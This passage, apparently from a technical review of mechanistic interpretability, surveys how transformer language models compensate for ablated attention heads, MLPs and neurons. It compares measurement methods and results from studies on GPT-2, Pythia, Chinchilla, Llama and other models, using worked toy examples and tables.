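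The share of compensation attributed to a component also depends on the denominator. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) splits the gap into the reduction in copy suppression, the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and normalisation. It counts losses as positive, so its "deficit" and "harm" are the direct and total effects with their signs reversed, and the gap is deficit minus harm. Zeroing ten of the heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 XL gave a gap of 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of that, the other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14. Copy suppression therefore accounts for 33% of the whole gap, but 39% of the 0.83 logits that the later components restored.

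In all these shares, the credit goes to whichever component writes the change to the final position. When a component helps by altering a later head's attention, the later head gets all the credit. Ahmad and colleagues object that reading contributions through the unembedding becomes less reliable further from the output, which they think is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers. They measure a component's contribution by replacing its activation with the value from the partner prompt and recomputing everything after it. They do this once in the unaltered model and once with the earlier signal weakened, and the difference between the two measurements is the component's response. This method can detect influence through other components, but the responses may not add up to the gap, because two components on the same path can both get credit for the same change.

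A component's share also isn't the amount of repair that would disappear if the component could not react. Head 11.10 tends to suppress more when 10.7 suppresses less, so holding 10.7 fixed would also change how much 11.10 suppresses. Measuring how much repair depends on a component's reaction requires a separate experiment that freezes the component.

### Reading the sign

A positive gap is evidence of compensation only if the ablated component was helping. The table shows five cases, with made-up numbers for a head whose clean contribution is 0.5 logits for or against the correct token.

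| Clean contribution | Direct effect | Total effect | Gap | What the later components did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 | Restored part of the loss |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 | Restored more than the loss |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.4 | Added to the loss |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Cancelled part of the gain |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.3 | Added to the gain |

The top and bottom rows have the same gap, +0.3, but the later components pull the output back towards its clean value in the top row and push it further away in the bottom row. Rushing and Nanda therefore expect a negative gap when the ablated head had a negative direct effect, and count a negative gap as downstream breakage only when the head's direct effect was positive. The average gap over a mixture of these cases can take almost any value, so it makes sense to separate tokens by the sign of the direct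 effect first.

The second row shows overcompensation, where the model does better without the head. Rushing and Nanda saw it on individual tokens, and Gupta and colleagues found it on average in their three smallest Pythia models.

"Breakage" is a slightly misleading name for the third row, because the later heads may be working normally but missing information they use. For example, a head that writes at the second "John" in the IOI sentence has no direct effect, so the gap equals its total effect. If ablating it lowers the logit difference by 1.0, the gap is −1.0. Many components both contribute directly to the answer and inform later heads. If ablating one of them lowers the logit difference by 0.4 through lost information and backup heads restore 0.4, the gap is zero. So compensation can occur even when the gap is zero, and a positive gap is the compensation that remains after subtracting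 any such losses.

### Slopes and variance explained

The gap varies from token to token, and researchers have tried several ways of summarizing it. McGrath and colleagues used regression. For each attention layer, they fitted a line predicting the compensatory effect from the layer's direct effect across 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. With restoration counted as positive, the slope would be 1 if later layers always restored the full direct effect. A slope of 0.7 means that on prompts where the layer contributes one logit more, later layers restore 0.7 logits more on average.

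A slope of 0.7 does not mean that later layers restore 70% of the loss, because the line need not pass through the origin. If later layers restore 0.5 logits on every prompt, the slope is zero, yet they restore the whole loss on prompts where the ablated layer contributed 0.5 logits and a quarter of it where the layer contributed 2.0.

The proportion of variance explained measures how closely compensation follows the direct effect, but not how much compensation there is. If later layers restored exactly a tenth of every loss, the regression would explain 100% of the variance, yet the model would still lose 90% of the contribution. McGrath and colleagues therefore also report the slope, which measures the amount. Their best fit, at layer 23 of 32, explained 92% of the variance, and the slope was below 1 at every layer after the thirteenth. The fits were poor at both ends of the network, because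 early layers have almost no direct effect and few components remain after the last layers to compensate.

The correlation also depends on which quantities are plotted. Rushing and Nanda plot the change in the logit, rather than the compensation, against the head's contribution. With no repair, their points lie on a line of slope −1. With perfect repair, they lie along the horizontal axis, with no correlation. They found heads with substantial contributions but no clear correlation, such as head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, and suggested that later components may repair these heads almost completely. A plot of compensation against contribution would show a strong relationship for the same head.

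### Fractions and the top 2%

The most natural summary is the fraction restored, which is the gap divided by the direct effect. In the toy model it is 1.6/2.0, or 80%. Averaging this fraction over real text is misleading because a typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens and almost none on the rest. If a head has a direct effect of 2.0 logits and a gap of 1.6 on one token, and a direct effect of 0.01 and a gap of 0.3 on another, the fractions are 80% and 3,000%, and their average is 1,540%.

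A gap of 0.3 on the second token can come from the normalisation leftover, which scales with the whole logit, or from the head's ordinary influence on later components. Neither shrinks as the direct effect approaches zero, so the ratio has no upper limit. Rushing and Nanda tried averaging such ratios over all tokens to measure the part of repair due to normalisation, but got values too extreme to interpret.

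Their main remedy was to keep only the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was highest. That leaves 20,000 tokens per head for the models they tested on a million tokens. The filter removes the tiny denominators and, for any head that helps on at least 2% of tokens, the negative direct effects. It also suits the question of what happens when a head performs the function it seems specialised for.

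However, the result applies only to those tokens, which may differ from the rest of the text. When a head strongly promotes the right token, other components are probably promoting it too. The head's output then points in much the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shrinks the stream by more than usual. Normalisation increases the existing logits in response, and so appears to repair more than it would on ordinary tokens, as Rushing and Nanda acknowledge. The filter also selects different tokens for each head, so a difference between two heads may partly come from the text they were measured on.

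Filtering tokens by how much repair occurred is riskier than filtering them by direct effect. For the neuron experiment described above, Rushing and Nanda kept the 2% of tokens on which the last MLP repaired the most. This is a reasonable way to study how repair works when it happens, but it can't show how often repair happens, because they selected the tokens for having it.

Rushing and Nanda also clipped each token's fraction to between 0 and 100% when estimating how much normalisation repairs. Clipping limits the outliers but introduces a bias. If the fraction were −100% on half the tokens and +100% on the other half, the true average would be zero and the clipped average 50%. Their clipped figure for normalisation is about 30%, and they note that one could almost read it as the proportion of cases in which normalisation restores more than the head contributed. They present it as a rough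 indication that the effect exists.

Gupta and colleagues avoid both steps by averaging before dividing. Their fractional repair is the mean gap over all prompts divided by the mean deficit. In the two-token example this gives (1.6 + 0.3)/(2.0 + 0.01), or about 95%, and the token with the tiny contribution no longer dominates. However, this figure hides variation between prompts. If later components restored twice the loss on half the prompts and nothing on the other half, the ratio of means would be 100%, even though no prompt had exactly its loss restored. The measure also fails when the average deficit is close to zero.

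The compensated fraction can also depend on how much the experimenter removes. If we reduce A only to 1.0 in the toy model, the direct effect is −1.0 and E restores 0.5. If B responds in proportion to the loss, it adds 0.3 and the fraction stays at 80%. If B is a backup that does not react to a loss this small, the fraction drops to 50%. Ahmad and colleagues report proportional responses, which would keep the fraction fairly stable across ablation strengths, at least within the natural range of activations.

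This matters most when comparing models. The ten strongest copying heads contribute more to the answer in some models than in others, so ablating ten heads in each would compare responses to losses of different sizes. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models at the same deficit of 0.5 logits, estimated by interpolating between ablations of more and fewer heads. In a further test, they chose the heads on 1,000 prompts, partly ablating the last one where necessary to reach the intended deficit. They then applied the same interventions to 2,000 new prompts and kept all of them, including those on which the heads contributed little, so the average does not depend on selecting tokens where the ablated heads mattered most.

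## How much compensation has been measured

Most of the compensation figures that researchers cite come from four studies published between 2022 and 2024. The models they tested are now old, but later work still uses their methods and disputes their conclusions.

### Knocking out three heads in GPT-2 small

When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three Name Mover Heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), the margin for "Mary" over "John" fell by 5%, from 3.56 logits to about 3.4. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 already pushed against "Mary" in the clean run, so the researchers called them Negative Name Mover Heads. They speculated that such heads help the model hedge, which limits its loss when the favoured answer is wrong.

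Wang and colleagues left the three heads knocked out and measured the direct effects of all the other heads again to see what had made up for the loss. Heads that had added little to the margin in the clean run now added the most. The negative heads reduced the margin less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, now increased it.

"Interpretability in the Wild" selected eight of the heads that had grown in importance and named them Backup Name Mover Heads. The paper describes the choice as arbitrary. It left out heads that already had another role in its account of the task and kept those whose effect exceeded 2%. The eight heads behaved quite differently from one another in the clean run. Four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) closely resembled Name Mover Heads. Two (10.2 and 11.9) attended equally to both names and copied both. Head 11.2 mostly copied the first "John", and 9.7 attended to the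 second "John" and lowered the margin. For 11.2 and 9.7, part of the improvement after the knockout may come from copying the wrong name less.

This kind of redundancy is easy to miss. Wang and colleagues built a reduced version of the circuit without backup or negative heads, and it came within 0.1 logits of the full model's margin. Only when they knocked out whole classes of heads in both did the full model keep a much higher margin than the reduced circuit. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the model and their complete circuit of 26 heads differently. The largest difference they found was 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original margin. The list of components that matter after an ablation is therefore probably still incomplete.

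McDougall and colleagues calculated that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the repair on this task, as given earlier. It is not entirely clear which heads they ablated. The paper's text describes ablating all three Name Mover Heads, but the caption of the plot that the 39% comes from mentions only the two in layer 9 (9.6 and 9.9).

They also tested whether later heads respond to how strongly the residual stream already predicts "Mary", which would show up along that token's unembedding direction. They ablated the Name Mover Heads and head 10.7, and passed only part of the resulting change to the queries of later heads, either the part along the "Mary" direction or everything else. For most backup heads, leaving out the "Mary" direction made little difference, so something else in the Name Mover Heads' output must determine whether these heads act. The negative heads depended partly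 on the "Mary" direction.

The negative heads' response also occurs outside IOI sentences. On OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data, McDougall and colleagues removed everything head 10.7 does except copy suppression, which preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. Compensation can also increase suppression. When they cut the paths through which 10.7 influences later components, the loss rose, and about half of the rise came through head 11.10, which suppresses more when 10.7 has suppressed less.

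### Whole layers of Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues went beyond three heads in a small model and tested every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They took prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements, and kept only those the model could complete correctly. For each prompt, they ablated each attention layer and each MLP in turn.

Direct and total effects correlated poorly except in the late layers, partly because early layers act almost entirely through later ones. In most layers, the total effect was also smaller than the direct effect.

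One of their examples shows where the difference came from. After they ablated the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed considerably more to the top token than in the clean run, while the other attention layers barely changed. Several MLPs that had been pushing the top token down now pushed it down less. McGrath and colleagues named the later attention layer's increased contribution the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads, though they note that the comparison is loose because the output still falls on average.

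Across the whole dataset, the two responses together restored an estimated 70% or so of the lost logit at middle layers, where compensation was strongest. This figure probably comes from the regression slopes, in which case it need not equal the fraction restored on a typical prompt.

The mix of the two responses changed with depth, and later attention layers contributed much more after ablations in earlier layers. By layer 22, the MLPs' response tracked the loss much better than the attention layers' response did, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from the MLPs. The fit was also closest at layer 23, so the 92% of variance explained mostly reflects anti-erasure and is weak evidence that attention layers take over from one another.

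The choice of token may have contributed to this. McGrath and colleagues measured the model's top-ranked token, and they found that late MLPs tend to lower the probability of whichever token ranks highest. The MLPs might have suppressed a different token less in the clean run, such as the actual next token in a text the model predicted poorly, and so had less suppression to remove.

Compensation does not require dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any single one. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 small learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, but the Chinchilla model also compensated, and it was trained without dropout. McDougall and colleagues likewise found copy suppression, in a weaker form, in Pythia models trained without dropout. Dropout could still have strengthened the effect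 in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent occasionally breaks components during training, which would favor networks that are robust to such failures even without dropout.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts and IOI sentences cover a narrow range of text, and a whole attention layer is a large component to ablate. Rushing and Nanda therefore used resample ablation on individual heads, with ordinary text as input, and measured the gap for each head and token. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens of the Pile, the Pythia models' training data.

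Averaged over the whole sample, many heads showed partial repair. The same held in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, most clearly for heads in later layers. Even heads in Pythia-1B's last layer showed repair. No attention layer or MLP can react to those heads, so only the normalisation scale can explain this repair.

Repair varied a great deal between heads, even in the same layer. Rushing and Nanda say that simple rules, such as later components repairing 70% of the direct effect of every late head, are plainly false on their data. Repair of a single head also varied from token to token. On 5,000 tokens of the Pile, heads 20.6 and 22.11 of Pythia-410M looked repaired on average, but on individual tokens the response ranged from almost nothing to far more than the head had contributed.

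Some of that scatter may come from the measurement. Rushing and Nanda often plot the head's original contribution instead of the change in its contribution, and these can differ on a particular token because a single replacement can also contribute something. The variation between heads is harder to explain this way, because it remains after averaging over many tokens.

Their conclusion is fairly reassuring for people who use ablations to find circuits. A circuit search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components matter far more than the rest, so a head that loses half its apparent importance to repair will usually still be counted as important. The exceptions are heads near the cut-off and heads on narrow tasks where repair is complete.

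#### Anti-erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda studied the last MLP in four models to find which neurons do the erasing. In each model, they ablated one late head with a large direct effect, kept the 2% of tokens on which that effect was highest, and ranked the MLP's neurons by how much of the loss each one restored.

A few neurons accounted for much of the repair. After the ablation of head 30.8 in Llama-7B, the most helpful of the layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of those tokens. Rushing and Nanda also observed, without quantifying it, that the top few neurons together often provided most of the layer's repair. In the two Pythia models and GPT-2 small, the top neurons typically opposed the correct token in the clean run and opposed it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, on average, only the top neuron did this, so the erasure account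 is less complete for the largest of the four models.

Different neurons do the repair on different text. For head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda took the tokens with the most repair and listed the ten most helpful neurons on each. No neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists. Rushing and Nanda suggest a link to suppression neurons, which other researchers had found to lower the probability of particular groups of related tokens. If each of these neurons opposes its own group of tokens, a different set would respond whenever the predicted word changes.

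The ranking exaggerates how concentrated the repair is. Among thousands of neurons, the one that moves most in the right direction on a given token will stand out even if most of its movement is noise, and it will be a different neuron each time. In the paper's appendix, the change is spread unevenly over many neurons. When the neurons in the Llama-7B layer are sorted from most helpful to most harmful, the roughly 7,000 in the middle account for less than 15% of all the change in the layer, and some 4,000 at the two ends account for the rest.

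#### Why spare heads might exist

Rushing and Nanda also asked why a model would have heads that can take over from others. They found that the Backup Name Mover Heads of GPT-2 small copy names on ordinary text, so they are not only backups. On IOI sentences, they may not copy the name because the Name Mover Heads have already done so. To test this, the researchers gave the backup heads the residual stream that the Name Mover Heads read, which is equivalent to deleting every layer in between. The backup heads then started copying the name.

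This fits what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, that each layer refines the prediction in the residual stream by correcting what is still missing. If one head's contribution is absent, a later head can supply it. They found some support for this in another experiment, in which they added a head's own output to the residual stream that the head reads and ran the head again. The contribution of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium fell in proportion to how much of its output they had added, as one would expect if the head adds only what the residual stream still lacks. But other heads contributed more when given their own output, and some did a mixture of both.

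The hypothesis does not predict that every head has a substitute. Rushing and Nanda had the impression, which they did not quantify, that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token are not repaired. These perform basic operations that many later heads rely on, and a later layer may not be able to redo the operations before those heads run.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Gupta and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia models, covered in the previous section, is the closest successor to these four studies. It measures the same effects that Rushing and Nanda did, but for groups of heads on a task where the heads' function is known.

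Ahmad and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They gave the models true and false statements that differ in one attribute and measured the margin between "true" and "false" answers. In each model they identified one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core. Replacing the core neurons' values with those from the opposite statement removed 52.7% to 56.6% of the margin, summed over the two kinds of statement. In Llama-3-8B the core was a single neuron, and replacing its value lowered the margin from 7.78 to 3.67.

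This was a total effect, so it already includes any help from later components. Compensation clearly did not hide these neurons as it nearly hid the Name Mover Heads. However, the researchers picked the core neurons for their reliably positive total effects, which excluded any neuron whose loss the model repaired completely. We therefore can't infer from this result how common strong compensation is among the other neurons.

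Later units did respond, sometimes strongly. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal, one neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B went from lowering the margin by 5.7 to raising it by 8.7, against a margin of 18.76 in the clean run. The effect of its counterpart in Llama-3-8B only went from −0.10 to +0.25. Some of the signal strengths tested were well outside the core neurons' natural range, so these swings don't estimate the response to an ordinary ablation. Renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, seven of the ten heads they could test opposed the Name Mover signal in proportion to its strength.

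*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports a much larger number, but for very small models. Ye trained transformers with four layers and four heads per layer to sort or reverse short lists of integers, then tested them on lists longer than any in training. Some components received large gradients, which usually indicate that a component matters, but ablating them one at a time made little difference. On the sorting task, ablating one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, whereas ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye attributes this 14-fold difference to components that compensate for one another.

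The factor of 14 overstates how surprising the result is, because it compares ablating several components with ablating one. If there were three components, adding their individual effects would predict a drop of 9.3 points, and the measured drop would be nearly five times as large. Results also varied widely across the ten training runs. In one run, the joint ablation lowered the score by 73 points and the individual ablations didn't lower it at all, while in another the drops were 14 points for the joint ablation and 9 for the individual ones.

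More importantly, Ye measured accuracy, not direct effects, so the experiment can't distinguish compensation from redundancy. Suppose two heads each add 2 logits to the right answer and the model needs a margin of 1. Removing either head leaves accuracy unchanged and removing both destroys it, although neither head reacted to the loss of the other. The gap between direct and total effects would be zero in both ablations. Ye's accuracy measure makes this more likely, since it counts a list as correct only if every number is right. To find heads that do react, one has to ablate a set first and look for components whose importance then grows, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does.

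Other recent work applies the term "self-repair" to different units. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports it among attention scores, the numbers a head uses to compute how much to attend to each position, in five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Gemma-2, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 families. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so lowering one score raises the weight on other positions without involving any later component. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data instead of text. When a layer was skipped, repeated or swapped, performance often dropped at once and recovered over the following layers. In TabPFN(2.5), it typically did not recover after changes to early layers.

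### The studies side by side

These results do not combine into a single estimate because the well-known figures measure different things. The 5% from Wang and colleagues is the loss that remained after compensation. The 39% from McDougall and colleagues describes how the repair is divided among components, and the 92% from McGrath and colleagues describes how closely the repair follows the loss. Of the well-known figures, only the 70% from McGrath and colleagues estimates how much of a loss later layers restore, and it applies to whole layers in one model completing facts it knows. Rushing and Nanda found no comparable figure for single heads on ordinary text. Averaging over the many heads in a layer may hide the differences that make single heads unpredictable.

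None of the models in the table has more than about 9 billion parameters.

| Study and model | Unit ablated | Ablation | Held fixed for the direct effect | Output measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small | Three Name Mover Heads together | Mean over sentences with three names | Other heads; MLPs and layer norms recomputed | Logit difference between the two names | Margin fell 5%; eight backup heads grew in importance |
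| McDougall and colleagues, GPT-2 small | Name Mover Heads together | Not specified in the main text | All other components, by projection | Logit difference between the two names | Two negative heads supplied 39% of the repair |
| McGrath and colleagues, Chinchilla 7B | One attention layer or MLP | Resample, 15 prompts | All other components and the normalisation scale | Centred logit of the model's top token | About 70% restored at middle layers |
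| Rushing and Nanda, GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models | One attention head | Resample | All other components and the normalisation scale | Centred logit of the actual next token | Partial repair that varies widely by head and token |
| Gupta and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | Ten copying heads together | Zero | All other components | Logits | Gap of 0.97 |
| Ahmad and colleagues, four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | One or two MLP neurons | Graded swap with the opposite statement | Nothing; they measured total effects | Margin between true and false answers | 52 of 81 later units moved against the signal |
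| Ye, four-layer models | Several components, singly and together | Mean or zero | Nothing; accuracy only | Share of lists entirely correct | Drop of 3.1 points singly, 43.8 together |

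## Freezing some heads and MLPs but not others

Measuring a total effect involves no freezing, so two teams that use the same ablation and output measure should get the same number. Their direct effects can still differ, because a direct effect depends on which later components each team freezes at their clean values. Wang and colleagues froze the attention heads and let the MLPs recompute, while McGrath and colleagues froze every later component, as did Rushing and Nanda.

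In the toy model, head A writes 2.0, head B writes 0.3, or 0.9 when A is zeroed, and the MLP E writes −0.5 times A's output. With the constant of 1.0, the clean logit is 2.3. The table gives the effect of zeroing A for each possible frozen set.

| Held at clean values | Free to react | Logit with A zeroed | Effect of zeroing A | Total effect minus this effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B and E | 1.9 | −0.4 | 0 |
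| MLP E | Head B | 0.9 | −1.4 | 1.0 |
| Head B | MLP E | 1.3 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| B and E | Nothing | 0.3 | −2.0 | 1.6 |

B is the only later head, so the row with B frozen corresponds to the IOI study's version of a direct effect. In that row, A appears half as important as it does in the row with everything frozen.

The gap, in the last column, includes only what the frozen components would have added if they had been free. With only B frozen, the gap is 0.6, which is B's extra output. E's reaction then counts toward A's own score instead of the measured compensation. Two papers could therefore correctly report gaps of 0.6 and 1.6 for the same head in the same model.

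### Does erasure count as part of a head's contribution?

Freezing all downstream heads and MLPs measures how much A itself writes towards the token. Freezing only the heads measures how much the output would change if no other head could respond, counting any processing by MLPs as part of A's influence. Freezing only the MLPs is less common, but it would help measure how much of the compensation depends on MLPs responding.

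The choice between −2.0 and −1.0 depends on whether E's erasure counts as part of A's contribution. There is a good case that it does. If E subtracts half of what A writes on every prompt, the output never receives more than 1.0 from A in any ordinary run, so it seems odd to say that the model "repaired" the loss of the other 1.0. On this view, B is the only component that compensates for the loss of A.

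The argument against leaving later MLPs unfrozen is that they rarely respond to only one head. McGrath and colleagues found late MLPs that suppress whichever token ranks highest, and such an MLP responds to everything that promotes that token. How much the suppression weakens when A is removed therefore depends on what the other heads write, so the −1.0 partly reflects those heads. Someone who wants to know what A does, rather than what happens to its output later, should freeze the MLPs too.

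With MLPs live, the measurement also includes downstream effects other than erasure. If E wrote +0.5 times A's output instead of −0.5, zeroing A with B frozen would lower the logit by 3.0, although A itself writes only 2.0. The extra 1.0 is downstream breakage, but it is counted as part of A's direct effect.

Wang and colleagues did not freeze the MLPs because they were studying attention heads. In early tests on GPT-2 small, the model still did the IOI task well when they knocked out any single MLP except the first. But when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer together, it could no longer do the task. The task therefore depends on the later MLPs, and each head's score in the study includes whatever those MLPs do with its output.

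Freezing the MLPs matters most where they do most of the compensating. At layer 23 of Chinchilla, nearly all of the response that McGrath and colleagues measured came from MLPs. If they had let the MLPs recompute when measuring the direct effect, they would have missed most of the compensation at that layer, though the total effect would have been the same.

### Freezing one component at a time

In the toy model, freezing the later heads means freezing one component. A real model has dozens of later heads, and to find out which of them matter for the repair an experimenter can freeze them individually. *Conditional Co-Ablation* defines the result as follows:

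repair(u | S) = m(ablate S) − m(ablate S, freeze u)

Here m is the output measure, such as the logit difference, S is the set of components the experimenter ablates, and u is the component being tested for a role in the repair. The experimenter first ablates S and lets all the other components react. Then they ablate S again, but hold u at its clean output while the rest react. If m is lower in the second run, u's reaction was helping to restore it. The difference in m between the two runs is the gap for a frozen set containing only u.

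In the toy model this gives 0.6 for B and 1.0 for E, the same as comparing each component's direct contribution before and after the ablation. The two methods agree there because B and E don't read each other's output. In a real model, later components usually read the output of earlier ones, so suppose that E erases half of A + B instead of half of A alone. The clean logit is now 2.15, and the table shows what happens after zeroing A.

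| | Clean run | A zeroed, all react | A zeroed, B frozen | A zeroed, E frozen | A zeroed, both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| MLP E | −1.15 | −0.45 | −0.15 | −1.15 | −1.15 |
| Logit | 2.15 | 1.45 | 1.15 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Lost by freezing | | | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.30 |

B's direct contribution is 0.6 higher than in the clean run and E's is 0.7 higher, and these increases add up to the gap of 1.3. Freezing B and E one at a time gives 0.3 for B and 0.7 for E, a total of only 1.0.

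The difference comes from B. Its extra 0.6 reaches the output, but E also takes it as input and cancels half of it. Freezing B removes both the 0.6 and the 0.3 of cancellation, for a net loss of 0.3. Nothing comes after E, so freezing E removes exactly what it had added.

Whether the missing 0.3 is attributed to B or E depends on which we freeze first. If we freeze E first, the model loses 0.7, then a further 0.6 when we also freeze B, because E can no longer offset the loss of B's extra output. If we freeze B first, the model loses 0.3, then a further 1.0 when we also freeze E. The total is 1.3 in both cases. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.45 for B and 0.85 for E, but these averages are a conventional way to divide the total and don't describe what either component does.

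Repairs measured one at a time can also add up to more than the gap. Suppose the original toy model had another head, C, that wrote nothing towards the answer but reacted to the loss of A in a way that made B write more. Freezing either B or C would remove the same 0.6 of repair, because they are on the same path. With E's 1.0, the measured repairs would sum to 2.2, while the gap is 1.6. Measuring repair by direct contributions would assign zero to C.

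Freezing a component measures how much of the repair depends on its ability to react, including the effects of that reaction through other components. The amounts measured for different components generally don't sum to the total repair.

### Conditional co-ablation on the IOI task

*Conditional Co-Ablation* tried this on GPT-2 small by zeroing the three Name Mover Heads on IOI sentences built from a single template. The margin for the right name fell from 2.57 to 2.29. The clean margin is lower than the 3.56 reported earlier, and the 11% drop is larger than the original 5%, presumably because the prompts and the type of ablation differ.

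The three heads had been contributing 2.52 logits directly, so the gap is about 2.24. The eight Backup Name Mover Heads raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, which accounts for about half of the gap. Most of the rest came from the other 133 heads, which include the two negative heads. The combined direct contribution of those 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39.

The researchers then ablated the Name Mover Heads again and froze the eight backups at their clean outputs at the last position. The margin fell by a further 0.57, which is only half of the 1.11 that the backups had added by direct contribution, and a quarter of the gap.

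The changed toy model suggests that part of the difference arises because the negative heads suppress more when the backups write more for "Mary", so some of the extra output never reaches the margin. Freezing the backups removes both the extra output and the added suppression. The final normalisation may also contribute to the difference, since the researchers computed each run's contributions using that run's own scale.

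#### Choosing heads by how much their importance grows

The backup heads on this task were already known. To find them without using that knowledge, the researchers ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the Name Mover Heads already removed, and rank the heads by how much the size of the effect grows. They measure this size as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its clean probability, so they don't need to know which answer is right.

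This ranking put the eight known backups near the top. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when the researchers ranked heads by their effect in the intact model. The result depended on ablating the Name Mover Heads first. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that were at a similar depth to the Name Mover Heads and did about as much damage. Ablating these sets first lowered the figure to about 40%, worse than chance.

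They then froze the top eight heads from this ranking and from several others, in each case after ablating the Name Mover Heads.

| Eight heads frozen | Further loss of margin | Known backups among the eight |
|---|---|---|
| The known backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Largest growth in importance (conditional co-ablation) | 0.90 | 4 |
| Largest effect after the ablation, ignoring growth | 0.03 | 1 |
| Random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |
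| Most similar activity to the Name Mover Heads | 1.97 | 3 |
| Highest score from a gradient method, GradDrop | 1.36 | 0 |

The heads picked by conditional co-ablation matter more to the repair than the known backups do, even though only half of them are known backups. This is not too surprising, because the original list of backups was drawn up loosely. The figure for random heads varied a lot (standard deviation 0.37), so some random sets probably did no harm.

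The bottom two rows are harder to interpret. Freezing eight heads, none of them a known backup, caused more than twice the loss of freezing the real backups. The most likely explanation is anti-erasure, in which a frozen negative head keeps suppressing a name at full strength even though the rest of the model now supports that name less. Consistent with this, the negative head 10.7 repeatedly appeared among the heads selected by another ranking, based on the change in each head's direct contribution, and freezing that ranking's top eight caused a loss of 1.62. The researchers warn against treating the loss as a share of the total repair or as proof that a set of heads is the right one.

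#### Growth in importance and repair are only loosely related

Conditional co-ablation would miss E because the method is designed to find components that take over, and E doesn't take over anything. In the changed toy model, ablating E raises the logit by 1.15 when A is present but by only 0.45 when A is gone. Because its effect shrinks, E gets a negative score and ranks near the bottom, even though freezing it lowers the logit by 0.7, more than freezing B does. B gets a positive score because its effect grows from 0.15 to 0.45.

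This may partly explain why the two measures agree so weakly elsewhere. The researchers compared them on four kinds of ablated heads in GPT-2 small: name movers, S-inhibition heads (which steer the name movers away from the repeated name), induction heads and duplicate-token heads. For each kind, they used three types of prompt, ranked the remaining heads by growth in importance, and then froze each one individually on fresh prompts to measure its repair. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only +0.123, with a 95% interval from +0.047 to +0.201. The correlation was about +0.2 for name movers and induction heads and only +0.03 for duplicate-token heads.

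A correlation of 0.123 is real but small, so a head's place in one ranking barely predicts its place in the other. The figure may slightly understate how well the method works, because it covers every remaining head, and most of them probably contribute almost nothing to the repair, so their order would be mostly noise. Still, growth in importance can't replace the freezing experiment for measuring how much a particular head repairs.

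The method works better for filling out an incomplete circuit. The researchers measured the difference between a circuit's response and the full model's response to losing the Name Mover Heads. The difference was 0.47 logits for a circuit without backups, 0.24 after adding the eight heads from conditional co-ablation and 0.50 after adding eight random ones. Adding the heads with the largest effects after the ablation reduced it further, to 0.18, although freezing those heads had almost no effect. Apparently a circuit can come close to the full model's response without reproducing the mechanism behind it.

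### Freezing only the attention weights

An experimenter can also freeze only part of an attention head, by holding its attention weights at their clean values while letting the information it copies change.

Suppose B's output in the original toy model is an attention weight times a value. In the clean run the weight is 0.2 and the value is 1.5, which gives 0.3. When A is zeroed, B's output could rise to 0.9 in two ways. If B attends more to the right name, the weight rises to 0.6 and the value stays at 1.5. If it copies something different, the weight stays at 0.2 and the value rises to 4.5. With the attention weights frozen and everything else free, zeroing A has an effect of −1.0 in the first case, because B's output stays at 0.3, and −0.4 in the second, because B's output still rises to 0.9.

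*Whose Effect Is It?* applies this kind of freezing to pairs of sentences that lead to different next tokens. It copies the residual stream at one place, meaning one part of the sentence at one layer, from one run into the other, then repeats the copy with all later attention weights frozen. Across 18,221 places in six models with up to about a billion parameters, the copied states kept 0.90 of their summed effect under freezing, so only about a tenth of it depended on changes in where later heads attended.

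Copying only part of the state gave quite a different result. This experiment used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in the residual stream so that copying the state along it changes the model's answer as much as possible. Freezing the attention weights removed 39% of the summed effect of these directions. Copying along the learned directions often changed the answer more than copying the whole state did, and freezing removed 58% of that excess.

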